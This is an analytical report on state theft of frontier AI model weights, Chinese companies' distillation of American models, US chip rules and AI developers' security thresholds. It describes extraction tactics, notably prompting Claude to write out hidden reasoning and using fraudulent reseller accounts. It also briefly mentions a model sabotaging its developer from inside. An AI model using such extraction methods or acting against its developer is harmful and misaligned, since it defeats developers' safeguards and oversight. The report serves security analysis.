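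The scenario may also include only one theft because that makes a better story. A critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that an arms race with a Chinese company is the scenario's primary driving plot. One theft keeps China close enough to frighten the Americans but not close enough to win. That doesn't make a single theft unrealistic, but it is a reason not to infer much from the number. If the first theft succeeds, a second seems more likely than not.

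A state that expects several chances to steal models also has less reason to wait for the best one. China held back from stealing Agent-1 because it thought it could steal only once. If it had expected another chance, it could have stolen Agent-1 in mid-2026, gained a little over a month of progress, and learned how to run a stolen model before a more valuable one was available. AI companies should therefore expect attempts to steal models that speed up research only slightly, especially if their security is poor.

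### The assumptions in December 2026

For most of 2025 and 2026 the scenario looked too fast, and its authors repeatedly changed their forecasts. They had considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to reach human level, though their median dates were somewhat later, and in July 2025 they pushed their median for fully automated coding back by a year and a half. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had meanwhile moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasts had become only slightly shorter by August.

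The forecasts changed much more in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

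The factor of 1.7 covers all progress, including progress from extra computing power. If algorithms account for half of progress, as in the scenario, a factor of 1.7 corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 2.4. This is between the multipliers of the latest Agent-1 (2) and Agent-2 (3), and would put reality perhaps two months ahead of the scenario rather than five. On either reading, if METR is roughly right, the best American models of late 2026 are about as useful for research as the model that China decides to steal in the scenario.

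A foreign government that follows such forecasts would have had good reason to wait in August and much less reason in November. It would be deciding under great uncertainty, because the forecasters changed their estimates by more than a year within three months. An intelligence service could reasonably prepare early, so that it can act whenever its government decides to.

Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that if an American company trained such a model soon, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe and "maybe even" the weights. Their claim about the weights is more cautious than the scenario, and it fits Dean's view that secrets are harder to protect than weights.

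The scenario's assumption of a single clear leader has become less plausible. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commenter who appears to be one of the scenario's authors concedes that the race between companies is closer than they had realised. A closer race makes theft easier, because a state can target whichever of several similar companies has the weakest security. If two companies have equally good models and a thief has an independent 20% chance of stealing each, it has a 36% chance of getting at least one. Tighter security at the first victim also does little good if the others don't tighten theirs.

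China's AI companies were still competing with each other in December 2026, whereas in the scenario the government begins to merge them that summer. If an intelligence service gave a stolen model to one company, that company would have only a fraction of the country's chips. Giving it to all of them would put more chips to use but make the theft much harder to keep secret. The government could still force a merger after the theft, but this would take up some of the months when the model is most valuable.

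"AI 2027" also assumes that smugglers would bring about 60,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into China by mid-2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from November that at least two Chinese data centres contained banned GB200 and GB300 chips. The report supports the assumption that such chips reach China, but not the number. The same digest notes that Nvidia has stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia because of tighter American rules. In the scenario, the United States tightens its chip restrictions only in August 2027. If the new rules work, a stolen model would help China's research less than "AI 2027" assumes, and stealing algorithms would become relatively more attractive.

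## Chinese companies' distillation of American models, 2024 to 2026

If a developer sells access to its model, a company with a worse one can send the model millions of questions and train its own on the answers. Chinese companies have been doing this with American models since at least late 2024, often through accounts they weren't supposed to have. This practice, called distillation, costs far less than stealing a model's weights and has so far carried little risk. But it works only on models that the developer sells access to, and by late 2026 American companies weren't selling access to their strongest ones.

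### How distillation works

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 to make a small image or speech recognition model (the student) imitate a large one (the teacher). In the original method, the student learns the probability the teacher gives to each possible answer. Commercial developers don't show customers enough of these probabilities, so a company that distils someone else's model uses its written answers instead. The company sends the teacher many prompts, such as programming tasks, discards the poor answers, and trains the student to predict the good ones word by word. The most useful answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which developers often hide. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek avoided this obstacle by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

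Distillation gives the student model a good start on a skill but doesn't make it a copy of the teacher. Much of the rest comes from reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the student has to produce these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power. A company can't get this part of the training from Claude, however many accounts it has.

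### What the companies did

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving nearly 25,000 more accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Main targets |
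|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Agents' reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Agents' coding and use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and outsiders can't check them. Alibaba's exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, at about 640,000 a day, so the publicity in February did not deter other companies.

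Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies in its February disclosure got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic still traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before it ended. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that a company trying to catch up highly values the best model it can reach.

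Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, or pieces of words. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost $2 million to $6 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, so they may well have paid less. By comparison, RAND puts the budget of an ordinary state operation at up to $10 million, and the operation may fail.

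Distillation also makes up for a shortage of chips. Another company's data centre produces the training data, and Lambert points out that getting access to a "banned" model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason why companies with few chips copy others. Many of the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most computing power, so a company with less can't count on reaching the front through its own innovations.

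### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026 the American government made its own accusation in an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the government's cyber-defence agency, CISA. The agencies wrote that StepFun, Z.AI and the four companies in the table had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and wrote that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but their summary gave no figure for either saving. They also called DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of obtaining the distilled data.

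Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies listed models that DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not released until August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of its models, but not for the R1 it released in January 2025. The discrepancy may just be careless drafting, but it is a reason for caution about the advisory's account of which American model helped which Chinese one.

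China replied the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", and the ministry told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, as reported by Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. It also described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, added that the advisory contained no evidence.

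The charge of a double standard is partly fair. American companies routinely distil their own models, and at least one has used a Chinese model too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its model Inkling. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for anyone to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. The American complaint is mainly about the fake accounts and the breaches of the terms of service.

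### How much ability distillation transfers

Independent experts generally think that distillation transfers much less of a model's ability than the three agencies imply. If it transferred most of that ability, hardly anyone would need to steal weights. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and that it helps them. She said distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training but can't "steal" a model wholesale. She could not tell from public information how large the effect was, but she thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

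Lambert reached a similar view by looking at the quantities. He called the effect on DeepSeek negligible, because 150,000 exchanges are barely enough for a serious experiment. Moonshot and MiniMax took enough to improve the later stages of their models' training. For comparison, the builders of Olmo 3, an American open model, used about 20 billion tokens for the stage in which a model learns from example answers. Even so, Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months. Training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes another model worse, and finding out which answers help is itself a research problem.

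Lambert went further in the summer, arguing in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. He expects it to help most when a company enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The agencies wrote that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had an impact. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish, but Lambert knows much more than most people about how long such training takes.

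Two bloggers are at least as sceptical. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that people have oversold the effect of distillation and that Chinese laboratories would not suffer massively without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would set the laboratories back temporarily and hurt independent companies most, because the big technology firms have plenty of their own data.

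The best evidence on the other side came in November, after American companies had improved their defences. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but didn't. Someone familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on the new safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This evidence comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model, and Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month. The delay fits Interconnected's prediction of a setback for an independent company. Losing access to American models probably delays a company like Z.AI by some months but is unlikely to stop its progress.

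Distillation is still a partial substitute for stealing a research model, because the companies targeted coding, tool use and long tasks, which are much of what makes a model useful for AI research. The companies could also use American models for research directly. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work on its own internal software. A company that does this gets some of the research speed-up without stealing or distilling a model.

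Unlike a thief, a company distilling a model uses it under conditions the developer sets, and Anthropic might read what MiniMax is working on. The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less.

### Companies and intelligence services

The campaigns are evidence about Chinese companies, and only indirectly about the Chinese state. "Awareness" means that officials probably knew about the campaigns, not that they ordered them, paid for them or supplied spies. The companies acted like competitors that wanted a better product sooner, and Anthropic could match the timing of MiniMax's campaign to its own public release plans. The companies had broken a contract, and Toner treats distillation as one kind of misuse of a commercial service. Breaking into a developer's network to copy its weights would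 be a crime, would require quite different people, and could lead to retaliation against China itself.

The 45 million exchanges don't prove that China would mount a top-priority operation. If anything, the campaigns gave the government a reason not to, because Chinese companies were getting part of the benefit for a few million dollars each and officials could deny any involvement. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the companies' position as a high expected benefit at almost no expected cost, and recommends trade restrictions and sanctions to change that. If these measures deterred distillation, they would also make theft more attractive by comparison, a side effect the article doesn't consider.

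The Chinese government can use the capabilities its companies acquire. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The government would presumably have even less trouble getting a Chinese company to run a model that government spies had stolen.

Toner's other examples are closer to espionage. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google employee, of taking large amounts of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. None of these thieves is known to have taken a frontier model's weights, which Toner calls the companies' "crown jewels".

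### Models that nobody can buy

Chinese companies can't distil models that developers never offer to customers, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release. The plausible reasons thezvi lists for holding it back include that it may be too specialised or too dangerous, and that releasing it might speed up Anthropic's rivals.

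By November, withholding models had become a much bigger question. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, with rapid advances in fields including AI research, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

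The staff worry mainly about losing control of the models, not about China. But if the companies do keep them internal, a follower can no longer use the cheap option of renting and distilling them, and stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The power rule from the earlier worked example can show by how much. Suppose an American model has a research multiplier of 5. If the developer sells access, a Chinese laboratory that rents and distils the model might get a multiplier of 4, and stealing the weights would then add only about one month of progress over six months. If the developer withholds the model, and the laboratory can get a multiplier of only 3 from what it can still rent or distil, stealing the same weights would add 2.1 months, about twice as much.

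In February, Lambert wrote that if models became so valuable that distillation was an extreme risk, developers would offer them only inside their own products, though he didn't expect any leading company to do so soon. Mills describes a version of this as one possible solution, in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A customer who gets a finished proof or a drug design learns much less about the model than one who can ask it anything. But if Anthropic trains its public models on data from its internal ones, someone who distils the public models still gets a little of the internal models' ability.

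There is a good argument that states would be less likely to steal a model that its developer never releases. Fewer outsiders would know that it exists or how good it is, and an intelligence service would struggle to persuade its government to spend $1 billion stealing a model that nobody there has tried. Beria doubted even genuine documents about the atomic bomb. An internal model can also run in fewer places. Anthropic sells Claude through other companies' cloud platforms as well as its own, and each additional site that holds a model's weights gives a thief another target.

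In late 2026, however, any government could learn from the news that Anthropic and OpenAI had much better models than the ones they sold. Anthropic disclosed that Model 2 existed and published its score on the test of whether a model can substitute for researchers. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model solved hundreds of other problems. A government wouldn't know from this exactly how much better the models were at AI research, but a few well-placed employees could tell it. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warned that Chinese hackers might come to know more about American internal models than American officials did.

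Companies could publish less, but the public and the government have good reasons to want this information. Toner urged Congress to consider how companies could share data on their internal use of AI and their progress in automating research. She thought such disclosures overlapped very little with trade secrets. They do reveal little about a company's methods, but a figure for how much a model speeds up research is also the best available guide to whether the model is worth stealing. Companies could avoid most of this problem by giving the exact figure only to the government or an independent auditor, two options Toner describes.

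### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese, so anyone who downloads one is roughly as far behind the frontier as Chinese developers are. Just Security puts their average lag since 2023 at about seven months.

SCSP's figures suggest a shorter lag. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The best American score had risen by 21 points in roughly a year and a half, from about 142 in January 2025. At that rate, the five-point difference between the two models represents a little over four months. The true lag is probably somewhat longer, because Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look closer than they are, and Anthropic has since released a newer model than Fable 5. The gap may also be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s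 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that it could reach nine months. A reasonable estimate is that Chinese models are about six months behind the best public American models, with four and nine months as plausible limits.

Nobody publishes how far open-weight models lag behind AI companies' internal models. If the internal models are three to six months ahead of the public ones, which is a guess, the best open-weight models are nine months to a year behind them. A stolen model loses most of its value once something equally good is free to download. By these estimates, a public model stolen on the day of its release would stay ahead of open-weight models for about six months, and a new internal one for up to a year. A thief who wants help with AI research therefore has reason to prefer the internal model, both because it is better at the work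 and because it takes longer to go out of date.

A short lag also makes it easier for a government to wait. An official would find it hard to justify a risky theft if the country's own companies will have an equally good model within months. Theft becomes easier to justify if the lag grows, even if American models are no better than expected.

A student model can beat the teacher it was distilled from if its developer trains it well afterwards. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because it had learned so well from versions of Opus. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent therefore overstated the case when he said in September that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". But a student is unlikely to get ahead of a company that has a better, unreleased successor to the teacher.

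### The chip rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies used to get round American limits on chip exports by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security now restricts this with a rule that it said was meant to stop such evasion (BIS, 2026).

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises a US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. An exporter needs a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is around 760 Nvidia H200 chips at about 15,800 units each, or 95 servers. Data centres that share work over a network count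 as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The same rule formally removed the export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. Stealing weights is still illegal, but the government's main restriction on Chinese access to American AI now covers chips and not models.

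The rule indirectly makes stealing a research model less useful, because Chinese companies that lose their rented chips abroad will need more of the chips in China. The government couldn't then give those chips to a stolen model without slowing the companies' own training. China already had only about 14% of the world's high-end AI computing power, against 74% for the United States, according to a 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. The rule wouldn't directly take away the chips that Chinese spies planned to use, since they would be unlikely to run stolen weights in a commercial data centre in Malaysia, where the operator might notice.

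Losing overseas computing power also closes off other ways to catch up, which makes theft more attractive. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of its overseas computing power. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 might slip into 2027. Distillation becomes harder too, because a student model needs chips for reinforcement learning even when another model supplied its training examples. A state whose own companies are slowing down gains more from stealing a finished model, and the stolen model stays useful for longer.

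These effects could roughly cancel out. In the earlier example, a state whose own AI would have improved from a multiplier of 3 to 5 within six months gained about one month from stealing a model with a multiplier of 5. Suppose the rule halves both the number of copies of any model that the state can run and the speed at which its own models improve. The stolen model then gives a multiplier of only 3, but the state's own models would have gone from 2 to 2.5, so the state still gains about one month from the theft. If the state can run only a quarter as many copies, the gain falls to 0.6 months. If it can run half as many and its own models stop improving, the gain rises to 1.4 months.

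This leaves out the chips the state needs for experiments. If it also has half as many of those, each of these gains shrinks by about a third under the power rule. But the catch-up gain grows, because the state would otherwise wait longer for an equally good model, and uses such as hacking need far fewer chips. The rule is therefore more likely to reduce how much a stolen model helps Chinese AI research than to reduce China's overall interest in stealing one.

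## Anthropic's security threshold for automated research, and the companies' defences in 2026

A developer usually knows better than any foreign government how much its models help with AI research, so it could strengthen its security as those models become more worth stealing. Anthropic has had roughly this kind of rule since October 2024 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company has since defined the dangerous level of research ability much more precisely, but it no longer promises that its security will keep up.

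### How the promise changed

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, grouped Anthropic's safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). These levels cover limits on what a model will help with as well as protection against theft, so ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the British research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

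In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. It said it was worried that progress might become too fast for anyone to evaluate the risks, not that a state might steal the model. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. The lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, required ASL-3 security. The higher one, for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress, required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described as protection against theft by states.

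In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all insiders whom a state had compromised, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at this level. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the reasoning was that the main danger from a model at the lower research threshold was the model itself sabotaging the company from inside, which generally didn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

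That argument was reasonable in May 2025, when a stolen Claude would hardly have sped up anyone's research. It is much weaker for a model that does the work of several junior researchers, because a foreign laboratory could use the stolen model for the same work. According to the experts RAND consulted, the use of insiders is also one of the methods of attack in which states have the biggest advantage over criminals.

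Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It moves protection against states into the second category.

### The threshold in force since July 2026

Under version 3.4, a model can cross the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. An AI workforce that cost four times as much as the people it replaced would therefore count.

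The threshold can also be reached through acceleration, which requires Anthropic to see, or expect to see, AI capabilities advance at double the normal rate. Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The normal rate is the faster of the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

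Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, which requires an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9).

Automated research mainly improves algorithms and can't speed up the building of data centres much. If computing power still triples in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81 times. That is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Under the power rule from the earlier worked example, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about 16 times the research labour.

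| Research multiplier | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of all AI progress | Effective scaleup in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9× |
| 1.7 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 12× |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.16 | 13× |
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.45 | 24× |
| 16 | 3 | 2 | 81× |

By this rough estimate, a model that doubled every researcher's output would speed up AI progress by only 16%. The exponent used in the table is a guess, but any exponent below 1 would leave a large gap between doubling researchers' output and doubling the speed of AI progress.

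Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which some readers took to mean doubled productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it had meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole.

In July Anthropic also settled whether the threshold is crossed when AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose that easy improvements are running out and AI progress would fall to half its usual rate without help from AI, but a model that helps with research keeps progress at the usual rate. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway progress, but the model would still double the pace of a laboratory that had nothing like it, so it would be extremely valuable to steal.

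Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that its models had not crossed the threshold. To test whether a model can substitute for its researchers, Anthropic has it find the root cause of problems that staff have already solved. As thezvi notes, Anthropic thinks a model that scores 85% could replace its research staff. Model 2, the strongest model in the report, scored 62.8%.

The acceleration test may be closer to being met. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, which would put the company at about the threshold. But METR's range was wide, and Anthropic compares its current pace with its fastest sustained progress, not its average.

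According to thezvi, Anthropic treats doubled progress as a potential early warning, so crossing the threshold wouldn't mean that runaway progress had begun. The scenario Anthropic considers most important is an effective scaleup of a thousandfold to ten billionfold in one year. At the normal rate of ninefold a year, that would take between three and ten years.

### Theft pays before a model crosses the threshold

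A threshold designed to catch runaway progress is a poor guide to when a state will want to steal a model. In the earlier example, a model with a research multiplier of 2 was worth $3.9 billion to a state with no research AI of its own, enough to justify a top-priority operation. On the same assumptions, a model needs a multiplier of about 16 to double the pace of AI progress, so Banerjee's fivefold model would fall well short. A developer that waited for the threshold before preparing for top-priority operations could be an attractive target with weaker defences for years, or for months if progress is fast.

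METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* repeats the objection that AI could speed up research substantially before full automation. Anthropic's current threshold partly addresses this, since a model can cross it by accelerating research without completely replacing anyone. Anthropic wrote that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. An earlier threshold for security alone would fit the incentive to steal much better. For example, a company could strengthen its protection once its models increase research labour by 50%. OpenAI's staff surveys suggest its agents have already done this.

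### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

By the time its models cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to have completed "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development in one place and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. Its other plans include closer tests of its models' behaviour and risk reports that outsiders review. These plans don't commit the company to any particular RAND security level.

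Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry. It says a developer with such a model should make a strong argument that theft of the model's weights would not make anyone, even a team backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

SL4, the level Anthropic recommends, seems too low for the attackers Anthropic names, since it isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. An industry that followed this advice exactly would probably face fewer but more serious attempts at theft. Anthropic may have chosen SL4 because nobody yet knows how to reach SL5. Anthropic does allow the required level to depend on the strongest plausible attacker.

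Anthropic makes an exception for attackers who are bound by a credible safety regime, so developers who all follow the same enforced rules need not treat one another as threats to their weights. In principle, if Chinese laboratories had to meet the same safety standards, theft by China would be less dangerous by Anthropic's criterion, though American officials would still be concerned about it.

Anthropic says it separated its plans from its recommendations because of a collective action problem. If one company paused to improve its safeguards and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

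The argument applies more strongly to pausing than to security. A pause by one company achieves little if its rivals release equally capable models, whereas securing one company's weights protects them whatever its rivals do. But a state that wants a research model can steal a similar one elsewhere. In the earlier example, two companies have equally good models, and each has a 20% chance of having its own stolen. If one company cuts its risk to 2%, the thief's chance of getting at least one model falls only from 36% to about 22%. The collective action problem is therefore real when several companies have similarly capable models, as they did in late 2026, and mostly disappears when one is far ahead.

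Anthropic's remaining firm commitments depend on what its competitors do. If it has clear evidence that it is about to build a model that crosses the threshold and that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risks are contained. If all its competitors in the race can make such an argument, it will match their safeguards and delay if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, and that safeguard would be affordable for Anthropic, it will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay. OpenAI is close behind or ahead, and neither company is protected against states, so none of these commitments requires Anthropic to reach SL4 first.

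Critics can fairly say that Anthropic weakened its promise. Earlier versions required the company to stop if its security fell behind its models, whereas the current one requires it to explain itself. Thezvi now takes such documents seriously but does not expect the company to follow them literally. Thezvi expects it to rewrite a threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. Thezvi also thinks companies should sometimes make real sacrifices to honour a threshold they have come to think is wrong, because otherwise advance commitments mean little.

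Anthropic changed the definition of its research threshold three times between February and July 2026, while its models were getting closer to the threshold, so a government can't learn much from the policy about how well Anthropic will protect its models next year. The rewording did make the threshold clearer, and the company logged every change. An honest plan might also have been better than a promise Anthropic would have broken under pressure.

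### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "High" level when it helps as much as if every OpenAI researcher in 2024 had been given a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research, or when it cuts the time needed for a generation's worth of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI requires strong security controls at the High level and would halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

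OpenAI's High threshold comes much earlier than Anthropic's. OpenAI's staff survey implies a research multiplier of roughly 1.7, which makes the agents worth about two thirds of an extra colleague to each researcher. That is not far from the High threshold of one engineer each. The Critical threshold comes later than Anthropic's because it requires five times the pace instead of twice. OpenAI describes its High controls by type, such as access management and control of suppliers, and doesn't tie them to a RAND level, so an outsider can't tell from the framework whether OpenAI means to stop states.

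Google DeepMind tied its thresholds most directly to RAND's scale. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended roughly SL3 once AI had substantially accelerated AI progress, and roughly SL4 once a model could fully automate, at comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI. It too has warned that strong security at one company helps much less if other companies don't adopt it.

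The three companies thus agree that a model should have stronger protection when it can do AI research, but none of them had promised SL5, even for a model that could do all of it.

### The assessments reported in December 2026

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the security of both, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3 and that this was well below what protection against China requires.

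Anthropic objected to this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times story. An outside assessment could underrate a company, because the best defences are often secret, or overrate it, because outsiders don't see the forgotten accounts and misconfigured machines that an intruder would look for. Such an assessment could easily be wrong by half a level in either direction.

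The dispute matters little for theft by states, because Anthropic had already conceded that it could not stop some state attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security specialist's reading of Anthropic's 186-page report, explains that the company designed its ASL-3 protections to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no other frontier developer could stop such attackers either.

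The company lists ten controls on its weights. They include limits on how fast data can leave its systems, a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights, and a list of programs that may run. The public version of the report withholds caveats about six of the ten without revealing which six.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets. Better models help attackers faster than companies improve their defences. And the incentive to steal weights rises as Anthropic closes the legitimate routes to its models' abilities by checking customers' identities more strictly and making distillation harder. This last argument also applies to models nobody can buy, and it would hold even if the models were no use for AI research. A model's ability to automate research is therefore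 an additional reason to steal it.

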